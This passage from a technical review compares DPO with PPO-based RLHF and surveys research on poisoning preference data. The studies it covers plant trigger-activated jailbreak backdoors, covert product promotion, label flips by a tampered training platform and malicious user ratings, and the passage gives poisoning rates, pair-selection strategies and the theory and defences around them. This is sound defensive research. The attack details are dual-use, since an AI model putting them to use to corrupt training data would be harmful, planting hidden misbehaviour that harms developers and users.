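They then tested several explanations. Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. They also used pairs that all came from the fine-tuned model, to test whether reward models benefit only from more varied data. Online training starting from that model did only about as well as offline DPO, but an online round after offline DPO still raised the win rate, which more varied data would not explain. The separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's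 implicit reward did, even on data like the training data.

The explanation that survived is that judging a finished summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model sees the whole answer before giving a score. A policy has to choose the first word according to how good the answers beginning with that word are likely to be. Shi and colleagues give the optimal probability of each token as

π*(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(q(token) / β)

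where q(token) summarises the rewards of all the possible continuations, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write them. DPO has to learn q from the preference pairs, while the reward model only has to learn r. Reinforcement learning then does the work of turning r into a policy.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. When summaries were only two words long, the online round raised the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. When the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, the online round didn't help, because a judge would need to know that summary and could then write it out. These results fit the explanation well, although they come from one task and small models.

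Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for limited data. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error can shrink as k log(d) / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only as d / n. If 200 of 4,000 features matter, the numerators are about 1,660 and 4,000. The faster rate requires a method that searches for a small set of relevant features, which ordinary reward model training doesn't do explicitly. But in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models still learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data were scarce.

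### Comparisons of general quality

Larger studies had already found an advantage for online training. According to Song and colleagues, Tang and colleagues repeatedly found in 2024 that online methods beat offline ones, and concluded that training on the policy's own answers was essential. That same year, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO, and argued that PPO rules out some undesirable policies that DPO's loss permits. Swamy and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit Tang's group observed depends on the reward being easier to learn than the policy.

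In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to PPO. They trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general instructions and safety data. Llama 3.1 70B then compared the answers with reference answers on several qualities. The table gives the share judged at least as good as the reference. AlpacaFarm resembles the training data, while AlpacaEval and the multi-step instructions differ more from it.

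| | Factuality, AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, multi-step instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74% | 61% | 76% | 49% |
| PPO | 78% | 59% | 75% | 56% |
| DPO | 77% | 66% | 85% | 26% |
| KTO | 80% | 67% | 86% | 32% |
| ORPO | 78% | 62% | 81% | 44% |

DPO and KTO did best on factuality with unfamiliar instructions, where PPO did no better than fine-tuning alone. DPO and KTO also wrote much longer answers, which may account for some of their lead because Janiak and colleagues defined factuality to include completeness. The judge agreed with human annotators 78% of the time on factuality but only 63% on conciseness.

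The training settings also differed, with β set to 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. The researchers tuned PPO's penalty to keep the policy fairly close to the reference model, because needless refusals rose steeply when it moved further away. PPO may therefore have had less room to improve. They repeated the comparison on Qwen2, but without PPO. The study shows that DPO can do about as well as one PPO setup on an old model. This is weaker evidence about the methods themselves than Swamy and colleagues' matched runs.

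Among offline methods, the choice of loss matters a lot too. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on one preference dataset with nine existing losses and their own CPO, which adds a margin to DPO's loss that depends on the reference model's probabilities. These are some of the win rates on two tests of general conversation, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for answer length:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
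|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

KTO trails DPO by a wide margin here, but it matched or slightly beat DPO on factuality in Janiak and colleagues' tests. Rankings of the variants don't carry over well across different models, data and measures. DPO performs reasonably well in both studies.

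### Cost and iterative DPO

DPO is popular mainly because it is simpler than PPO and needs less compute. PPO uses up to four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. It also has to generate new answers throughout training, and small changes to its settings can make it unstable. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model. Because its training pairs are fixed, a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once before training and then remove that model from memory. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use as much compute as PPO, though. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that simpler algorithms such as RLOO need no critic, and that language model training may not require PPO's cautious updates.

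Iterative DPO is a compromise between the two approaches. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and people, a reward model or an AI judge pick a better and a worse one. The developer trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, then repeats the process with the new policy. Swamy and colleagues' online runs were single rounds of this kind. Iterative DPO loses some of DPO's simplicity, since generating 25 answers per prompt takes a lot of computation. Using a reward model or AI judge also brings back a scorer that the policy can exploit or an attacker can corrupt.

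Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO's objective comes close to RLHF's when pairs are sampled the right way. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy's implicit reward is still far from the true one. In their experiments, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. They also show that better sampling can't always make up for a policy's inability to represent π*. But if the reward model and the policy share the same limitations, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, because it concentrates its limited capacity on answers the policy gives.

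Developers can also use offline DPO and on-policy training one after the other, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Swamy and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and OpenAI's closed o1 as examples of on-policy reinforcement learning.

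## What experiments with corrupted preference data found

Developers get preference labels from crowdworkers, public datasets and users, and they can't check every one. Published estimates of how much of this data an attacker must corrupt range from 0.3% to 25%. The share depends on the training method (one prominent result is 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO), but also on what the attacker knows, whether the poisoned data contains a trigger, and how long training runs.

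### A backdoor that reached the reward model first

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator on a project that trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The annotator writes harmful prompts, as the job requires, but adds a secret trigger to each one and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who adds the trigger to a harmful request gets an answer, while the model still refuses harmful requests without it. A search for harmful text wouldn't expose the annotator, because safety datasets are supposed to contain such text.

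The researchers took about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, poisoned some at random, and used the set to train reward models from two sizes of Llama 2. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the safer answer in a test pair.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
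| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, so the reward models ranked the more harmful answer higher more often than not. With 5% of pairs poisoned, the reversal was almost complete (a model that is normally right 73% of the time would score 27% if it reversed every ranking). Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

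The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After one epoch of PPO (one pass through the prompts), the backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when the annotator had poisoned about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning that many may be impractical for a real attacker.

The backdoor is hard to carry through PPO because the attacker has little control over this stage. The policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can neither choose nor label what the policy learns from. The trigger appears during PPO only because Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one prompt in 200 contains it. The policy learns the backdoor from that prompt only if it happens to write a harmful answer and the reward model scores this answer well above the alternatives. The other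 199 prompts train it to avoid harmful answers.

The reward model's accuracy also overstates the effect of the poisoning. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas PPO responds to how much higher it scores. When the reward model ranked two answers the wrong way round, the gap between their scores was small at low poisoning rates and grew as the rate rose.

Poisoning 3% of the pairs was enough to implant a backdoor when PPO ran for two epochs, or when the annotator poisoned only prompts about murder. The murder backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. Two epochs at 3% exposed the policy to more triggered prompts than one epoch at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This suggests that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than the number of triggered prompts used to train the policy.

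Rando and Tramèr measured stealth by the average reward of answers to prompts without the trigger, and that average held steady. But in several of the paper's randomly chosen samples, models trained with 10% of the data poisoned answered such prompts with only an ellipsis, which a person reading the answers would have noticed.

### When optimisation amplifies the poison

The later stage of RLHF can also strengthen an attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably, with no trigger. Their attacker adds new pairs to a public dataset instead of relabelling existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats adding pairs and flipping labels as separate problems, since an attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the existing answers.

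The added pairs came to 1% of a Reddit preference dataset and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers also put some of the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, then used it to train an 11-billion-parameter policy over three rounds. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the one that scored highest.

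The reward models ranked clean pairs as accurately as before, but they now preferred planted answers to the original good ones about 88% of the time on the Anthropic data, up from 22%. In 18 of 24 cases, mentions of the target in the desired tone kept rising and reached at least 10% of prompts by the third round. When the desired tone was praise, these mentions reached at least 95% of prompts for all six targets on the Anthropic data and four of six on the Reddit data. Criticism was harder to plant. The strongest attacks were the easiest to notice because the model mentioned the target even in response to unrelated prompts.

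The attacks' success depended heavily on how often the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the target. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the policy's answers mentioned the target in the right tone. At a rate of 5.3%, the chance that at least one of 32 samples contains such a mention is 1 − 0.947^32, or about 82%, so the poisoned reward model usually has one to select. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be only 3%.

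Poisoning the reward model also mattered. When the researchers rescored the policies' answers with a clean reward model, it rarely picked an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. So they suggest taking the fine-tuning and preference data from different sources, which makes an attacker less likely to have access to both.

### The claim of 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO

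In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, using the same dataset and three models with about 7 billion parameters. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for the attack to work on DPO, whereas PPO needs at least 4%.

The two figures assume different attackers. Rando and Tramèr's annotator poisons random pairs. The attacker who poisons only 0.5% of the data needs a copy of the model already trained with DPO on the clean dataset, and chooses the pairs that this copy ranks most confidently. An annotator who labels a few hundred pairs would have neither the dataset nor the model.

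The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random, 2 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
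| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, attacking DPO required poisoning 4% to 5% of the preference data, about the same as for PPO, as Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. The paper's headline result therefore compares a well-informed attack on DPO with an uninformed attack on PPO.

The effect of corrupted data also depends on training length. On Llama 2, it took five epochs for the selected 0.5% to have as much effect as a random 4%. After two epochs, it had barely changed GPT-4's ratings. By comparison, Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for only one epoch. Gemma was affected sooner. After two epochs, the selected 0.5% lowered a clean reward model's scores for Gemma's answers to triggered prompts by 2.65 points, compared with 0.78 for Llama 2 and 0.29 for Mistral.

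Choosing which pairs to corrupt probably helps the attacker because DPO gives extra weight to false labels on easy pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect PPO from this kind of targeting.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. A reward model's loss weights errors in the same way, so selecting which pairs to poison should help against it too. Rando and Tramèr tested this by poisoning the pairs with the largest score gap according to a clean reward model. With 0.5% poison, the attack on the 7B reward model was slightly weaker than with random selection, leaving accuracy on triggered prompts at 49% instead of 43%. With 3%, it was stronger, at 29% instead of 38%. At 5%, random poison already reversed nearly all of the model's preferences on those prompts, so selection could add little. Two-stage training can't explain the failure at 0.5%, because PPO hadn't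 started yet.

Selecting which preference data to corrupt has also worked against reward models. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues that needed to flip only 0.3% of labels, carefully chosen. DPO may well be easier to poison for an attacker with inside knowledge, but none of these studies compared it with PPO at a 0.5% poisoning rate using the same selected pairs.

An attacker without access to the target model could use a different model to select pairs, which might also work on the target. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral's and Gemma's selections overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's barely overlapped with either. The researchers did not test whether pairs selected with one model would poison another. *DPOison-VL* (2026) extends this selection to models that also handle images, ranking candidate pairs by their predicted effect on the DPO update.

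Without the trigger, the attack on Mistral needed far more poisoned data. Selected pairs had to make up 25% of the data to have the same effect as 50% chosen at random. This is likely because honest labels on similar prompts contradict the false ones. With a trigger, the poisoned prompts have a feature that no honest prompt shares, so the model can learn the false preferences for those prompts and the honest ones for the rest.

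Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied β when training Llama 2 on data with 4% and 5% poison. A lower β made the backdoor stronger, as one would expect from the formula for the optimal policy, and training for more epochs generally did the same. A developer could therefore limit the damage with a higher β or shorter training, but the model would also learn less from the honest labels.

### Comparisons that change only the objective

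Pathmanathan and colleagues ran one direct comparison of PPO and DPO. They poisoned a random 10% of preference pairs, set β to 0.1 for both methods, and trained DPO for two epochs to match one for the reward model and one for PPO. The two methods did about equally badly. But 10% is roughly twice the rate needed to implant the backdoor with either method, so the test could easily miss a difference at lower rates.

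*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared five direct losses by using each to train Llama 2 7B on the same poisoned data. One, rDPO, adjusts DPO's loss to allow for wrong labels. Another, SLiC-HF, is an older loss that also compares the likelihoods of two answers. The attack aimed to make the model less helpful or less harmless when a trigger was present, and a separate reward model scored the answers. All figures are in points on the reward model's scale, relative to a model trained on clean data.

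| Loss | Drop in helpfulness, trigger | Change in helpfulness, no trigger | Drop in harmlessness, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 |

IPO resisted the attack best, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to its overfitting less. However, its helpfulness score also changed the most without the trigger, so part of its apparent resistance may mean that the attack also affected prompts without the trigger. The adjustment in rDPO made little difference. It seems better suited to errors scattered across the dataset than to false labels that all share a trigger.

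No loss in the table cut the damage by as much as a third, and the comparison doesn't include PPO. Baumann's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* extends Rando and Tramèr's backdoor to DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questions the robustness of all four.

A model trained with DPO can learn the poisoned labels without the attack succeeding. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. After one epoch, Pythia preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But on new prompts, Pythia gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted 30% of the time, and Qwen 7%.

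The paper suggests this happens because DPO trains only the gap between two answers. The Manacá developers had the same trouble when they tried to teach refusals with DPO. An attacker who plants answers the model would almost never write can run into this problem too.

### How much the model and the trigger matter

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of loss. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues used DPO on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention one of two companies or two political targets. Averaged over the four targets, the rate of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 in Qwen-1.5 14B.

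Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions of the target rose by 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, whereas the larger Yi model was more resistant than the smaller one. Results for a single model also varied a lot between targets. Llama 3.1 8B's mentions of one political target rose by 47 points, while its mentions of the other rose by less than 1.

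Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5%. For one company and Llama 3 8B, they fitted the equation

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention the company and r is the share of poisoned pairs. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. The fitted rate is 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% with 0.5%, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%.

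They conclude that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically, but for this model and target, the equation implies almost the opposite. The first 0.5% of poisoned data has almost no effect, and most of the effect appears between 3% and 5%, close to where random poison began to work in the other two backdoor studies.

That range depends on the trigger, though. With 3% of the data poisoned and the same company, changing only the trigger raised Llama 3 8B's result from 6 points to 97. Phrases that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best, but they would also be easier for a reviewer to spot.

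A developer who finds the trigger in the data and blocks it might still not be safe, because the backdoor may also respond to inputs that weren't in the data. In one test, the trigger was the year stated in the prompt. Clean pairs used one of two earlier years, and poisoned pairs used one of two later years. Qwen-1.5 14B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 18 to 19 for the poisoned ones. It was also about 19 for the two years after those, which had never appeared in training. *GREAT* (2025) deliberately builds backdoors that are meant to generalise in this way, responding to emotional wording the model hasn't seen.

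*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which an annotator flips selected labels to make the model write much longer answers, rather than harmful ones or advertising. This would raise the cost of running a commercial service, and reviewers looking for dangerous text would find none.

### A training platform that flips labels

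A developer can collect honest labels and still train on false ones if the training software changes them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) imagine a tampered platform with a hidden classifier. When a customer uploads preference data meant to reduce hate speech, the classifier finds the relevant pairs and the platform swaps their labels. Customers working on other subjects get normal results, so the platform could keep a good reputation.

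The test used 6,192 preference pairs, a quarter of which involved hate speech. Swapping the labels on all the hate speech pairs reduced a small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of a slightly larger model, based on GPT-2, from 66.7% to 63.4%. Swapping the labels on only a quarter of the hate speech pairs, about 6% of the dataset, lowered the GPT-2 model's accuracy by just one percentage point, which a customer would probably overlook.

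The researchers then trained three GPT-2 policies with PPO, the largest with 762 million parameters. After the attack, a clean reward model generally gave the policies' answers lower scores, but the pattern differed between sizes. These scores don't measure how much more hate speech the policies produced. The attack was easier because the customer's dataset concentrated on the attacker's topic. But someone who controls the software could change the loss or the finished weights directly, so swapping labels is a fairly limited use of that access.

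### Users who can only rate answers

The weakest attacker in these studies can only write prompts and vote on the replies. Under those limits, Hillel and colleagues had to get the model to write the false claim itself, which 7-billion-parameter models did in about half to two thirds of attempts. The researchers then trained Zephyr 7B on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the wag, an animal they had invented.

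Before training, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time. After training with KTO, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the malicious prompts also included the kind of question the attacker hoped to influence. After training with DPO on the same data, it chose the false claim 11% of the time, and the rate in open-ended answers was 5%. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but DPO appears far more resistant in these results.

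The KTO and DPO runs used settings matched as closely as possible, so this is one of the better comparisons of the two objectives. The gap may arise because KTO rewards an upvoted answer by itself, while DPO can reduce its loss by making the other answer less likely. Still, a learning rate that suits KTO may be too low for DPO, and the comparison covers only one model and one kind of claim.

In a test with KTO and fake financial news, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the share appeared to matter more. The difference may come from what the honest data covers, since ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't contradict a false headline, whereas honest labels on harmful prompts directly counteract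 a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary conversation. In open-ended answers about the invented animal or the news, the model went back to what it had said before, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were malicious. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers, but a single user of a large service could not supply half of its feedback.

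Insecure code was much easier to plant. With the standard 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, the model left out a security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues explain that the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to change which version it produced more often.

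## How many false labels an attack needs, and how training can resist them

Poisoning experiments test particular attacks, so they can't rule out a cleverer attack that needs fewer false labels. A proof can rule one out, but only for a model simple enough to analyse.

### A model with fixed features

In the usual simplified setting, a fixed function turns each pair of prompt and answer into a feature vector ψ with Euclidean norm at most 1. Training adjusts only a vector θ, and the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ). This resembles freezing a language model and training one linear layer that scores its complete answers.

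Write v for the chosen answer's feature vector minus the rejected answer's, so that v has a length of at most 2. Then

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = θ · v

and the gap between DPO's implicit rewards is β(θ − θ_ref) · v. The log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt, so researchers call such policies log-linear. A real language model also changes its features as it trains, which Razin and colleagues blamed for much of DPO's likelihood displacement.

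### How many pairs an attacker must add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset so that training produces the attacker's target policy. Their attacker knows the clean data, the reference model and the training method, and can write answers whose features differ in any way the attack requires. A weaker attacker would need at least as many pairs.

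Both training losses include an extra penalty on large parameters. For DPO it is (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|². For a linear reward model, which scores answers as ω · ψ, it is (λ/2)|ω|². Let D be the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model, and n the number of clean pairs. Leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, the results for single-turn answers are

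pairs needed against DPO ≥ λD² / 0.2785 − n

pairs needed against RLHF ≤ (λ|ω|² + 2n|ω|) / 0.2785

Here ω is a reward vector for which the target policy is optimal under RLHF. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, its length is βD. With λ = 1, β = 0.1, 100 clean pairs and a target 40 units from the reference model, DPO requires at least 5,600 added pairs, while 2,900 are enough for RLHF. At 80 units the figures are 22,900 and 6,000. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. With matching features, however, the ratio of the DPO figure to the RLHF figure levels off at 1/β², or 100 in this example.

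The DPO bound gives no information once n reaches λD² / 0.2785. With λ = 1 and the 42,500 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's backdoor experiment, it gives none for any target within 109 units. The comparison with RLHF fails at a much smaller n. At β = 0.1, DPO's minimum would exceed RLHF's maximum only for targets more than about 8,600 units away.

The number of added pairs proved necessary falls as n grows, because the proof has to allow for clean data that already point towards the target, in which case the attacker may need to add nothing. Only the number proved sufficient grows with n, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the clean dataset.

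### How many labels an attacker must flip

An attacker who can only flip existing labels is easier to analyse, because each flip has a fixed effect. With fixed features, a pair contributes −βwv to the gradient of the DPO loss, where w is the weight DPO gives the pair. Flipping the label reverses the direction of this contribution and changes the weight to 1 − w, so the pair contributes +β(1 − w)v. The flip therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the value of w and at any stage of training.

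If the model ranks a pair correctly with a lead of 2, w is 0.12. Flipping the label turns a push of 0.12 towards the chosen answer into a push of 0.88 away from it, a change of 1. If the model ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin, flipping the label turns a push of 0.88 towards the chosen answer into one of 0.12 away from it, which is also a change of 1. A false label gets more weight on an easy pair than on a hard one, but flipping the hard pair's label also removes a correct label that had a large weight.

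One flip therefore differs from another only in the length and direction of v. This helps explain why the pairs Pathmanathan and colleagues selected did so much damage to DPO. In this setting, those pairs have the largest β(θ − θ_ref) · v under a cleanly trained model, so flipping them pushes hardest against the direction in which clean training moved the model.

Now let g be the gradient of the whole clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the attacker's target. Training on the poisoned data can settle there only if the shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g. Each shift has a length of at most 2β, so

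number of flips ≥ |g| / 2β

If the required shift has length 6 and β is 0.1, each flipped label contributes at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 30 flips. An attacker who can accept a leftover gradient of length 1 needs at least 25.

Thirty flips would be enough only if every one had the maximum length and pointed in exactly the right direction. A second bound in the paper allows for pairs that point in different directions. If μ is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two of the vectors v, the combined shift from K flips is at most

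2β √(K + μK(K − 1))

With μ = 0.2, the minimum in the example rises from 30 to 66. Neither bound guarantees that an attack exists, because the available pairs may not combine to produce the required shift. Deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

A linear reward model has the same property. Flipping a label shifts the gradient of its loss by v, without the factor of β, so the shift has length at most 2. This bound limits how far an attacker can move the reward model, but the effect on the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

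### Two apparent conflicts with the experiments

Nika and colleagues' bounds can make DPO look harder to poison than RLHF. The best-known experimental figures suggest the opposite, but the attackers in those experiments had different knowledge.

If the reward model and the policy share the same features, the theoretical advantage also comes only from the λ penalties. Substituting ω = β(θ − θ_ref) then turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss, apart from those penalties. Without them, the same poisoned data would lead both methods to the same policy, in line with Swamy and colleagues' general result. With equal λ, the penalty on DPO is 1/β² times as strong as the one on the reward model, or 100 times at β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, and setting λ to zero removes the bound.

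Nika and colleagues also assume that RLHF finds the best policy for the poisoned reward model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, PPO did not find that policy in one epoch, and this gave much of the protection against poisoning.

The other conflict concerns β. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* points out that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed g may take more flips. Yet Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger. The catch is that g doesn't stay fixed. The honest labels' contribution to it is −β Σ wv, so β makes them weaker by the same factor. Without a λ penalty, β cancels and the bound becomes

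number of flips ≥ ½ |Σ wv|

where w is each honest pair's weight at the target. β now matters only through w. For a target that contradicts the honest labels, w gets closer to 1 as β rises, so a higher β means more flips.

Suppose 100 pairs all have the same v, and the attacker wants a policy for which (θ − θ_ref) · v is −5. At β = 0.1, that is an implicit reward gap of −0.5, which DPO learns when 62% of the labels favour the wrong answer. At β = 0.5, the gap is −2.5, and the attacker has to flip 92% of the labels. A small majority of false labels can therefore move the policy a long way when β is low, which agrees with the experiments. A λ penalty works in the opposite direction because its part of g doesn't shrink with β, and if the penalty were strong enough, a lower β could make the attack harder.

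### Losses designed for random errors

The earliest robust versions of DPO assume that wrong labels are accidents. One of them, rDPO, takes an estimated error rate e and replaces the ordinary loss ℓ on each pair with

[(1 − e) × ℓ(label as given) − e × ℓ(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

If each label is independently wrong with probability e, the average of this expression equals the loss on the correct label. At e = 0.3, the expression is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite one. This pushes the model harder towards whatever labels the data contain. When errors are random, the honest labels are in the majority, so the added push is in the right direction overall.

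The same boost applies to each label an attacker flips, which now shifts the gradient by βv / (1 − 2e), or 2.5 times as much as in ordinary DPO when e is 0.3. Another loss, DR-DPO, gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. Once the model has started to fit the false labels, DR-DPO can instead give less weight to correctly labeled pairs that contradict them.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested these losses on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A small frozen language model supplied 384 features for each answer, and training adjusted only the linear policy. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the longest v, or on pairs chosen to steer the model towards a target. The target was as far from the reference model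 as the policy trained on clean labels, but in the exact opposite direction.

The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better, but the divergence doesn't directly measure answer quality. The last five rows cover the paper's own defences and the penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|² that some of them use.

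| | Random flips | Longest v | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

When given the true error rate, rDPO removed three quarters of the damage from random flips, but under the targeted attack it drifted almost four times as far as ordinary DPO. Two other losses, WDPO and KLDPO, did slightly better than the paper's defences against the targeted attack, drifting by 0.103 and 0.107. They are designed for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data, and they drifted by about 0.09 to 0.10 even when nobody had tampered with the labels.

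### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang and colleagues published their own defences in October 2026. Trim-K doesn't try to detect false labels. The developer assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels, gives every pair the score β|v|, and discards the K pairs with the highest scores. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of v, so the attacker can't change a pair's score by flipping its label. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but multiplies the loss of each of the top K by

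exp(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

where rank 1 has the highest score. In the main experiment this gave the first pair a weight of 0.09, rising to almost 1 at the cut-off. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K and a larger one closer to ordinary DPO.

The guarantee limits how far the gradient can stray from that of DPO on the full, clean dataset, whichever K labels the attacker flips. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the discarded scores and δ the highest score that remains. For Trim-K,

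gradient error ≤ (Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first term is an upper limit on the error from discarding honest information, and the second accounts for flipped labels among the remaining pairs. Dividing their sum by the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends) gives a limit on how far the final parameters can move, which in turn limits the KL divergence. The limit holds for any length of training as long as the parameters stay within a bounded region. But the curvature can be tiny, which makes the limit very loose. The optional penalty increases the curvature, but it also keeps the model from learning as much from the honest labels.

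The gradient bound doesn't show that Trim-K resists false labels better than ordinary DPO, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For 1,000 pairs with K = 100, S = 15 and δ = 0.1, the bound for Trim-K is 0.025 + 0.011 = 0.036. With no defence, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most S / N, or 0.015. The Trim-K formula adds to S / N, so its bound is always larger than the one for ordinary DPO. The true error from trimming may be far below its bound, so the method can still help.

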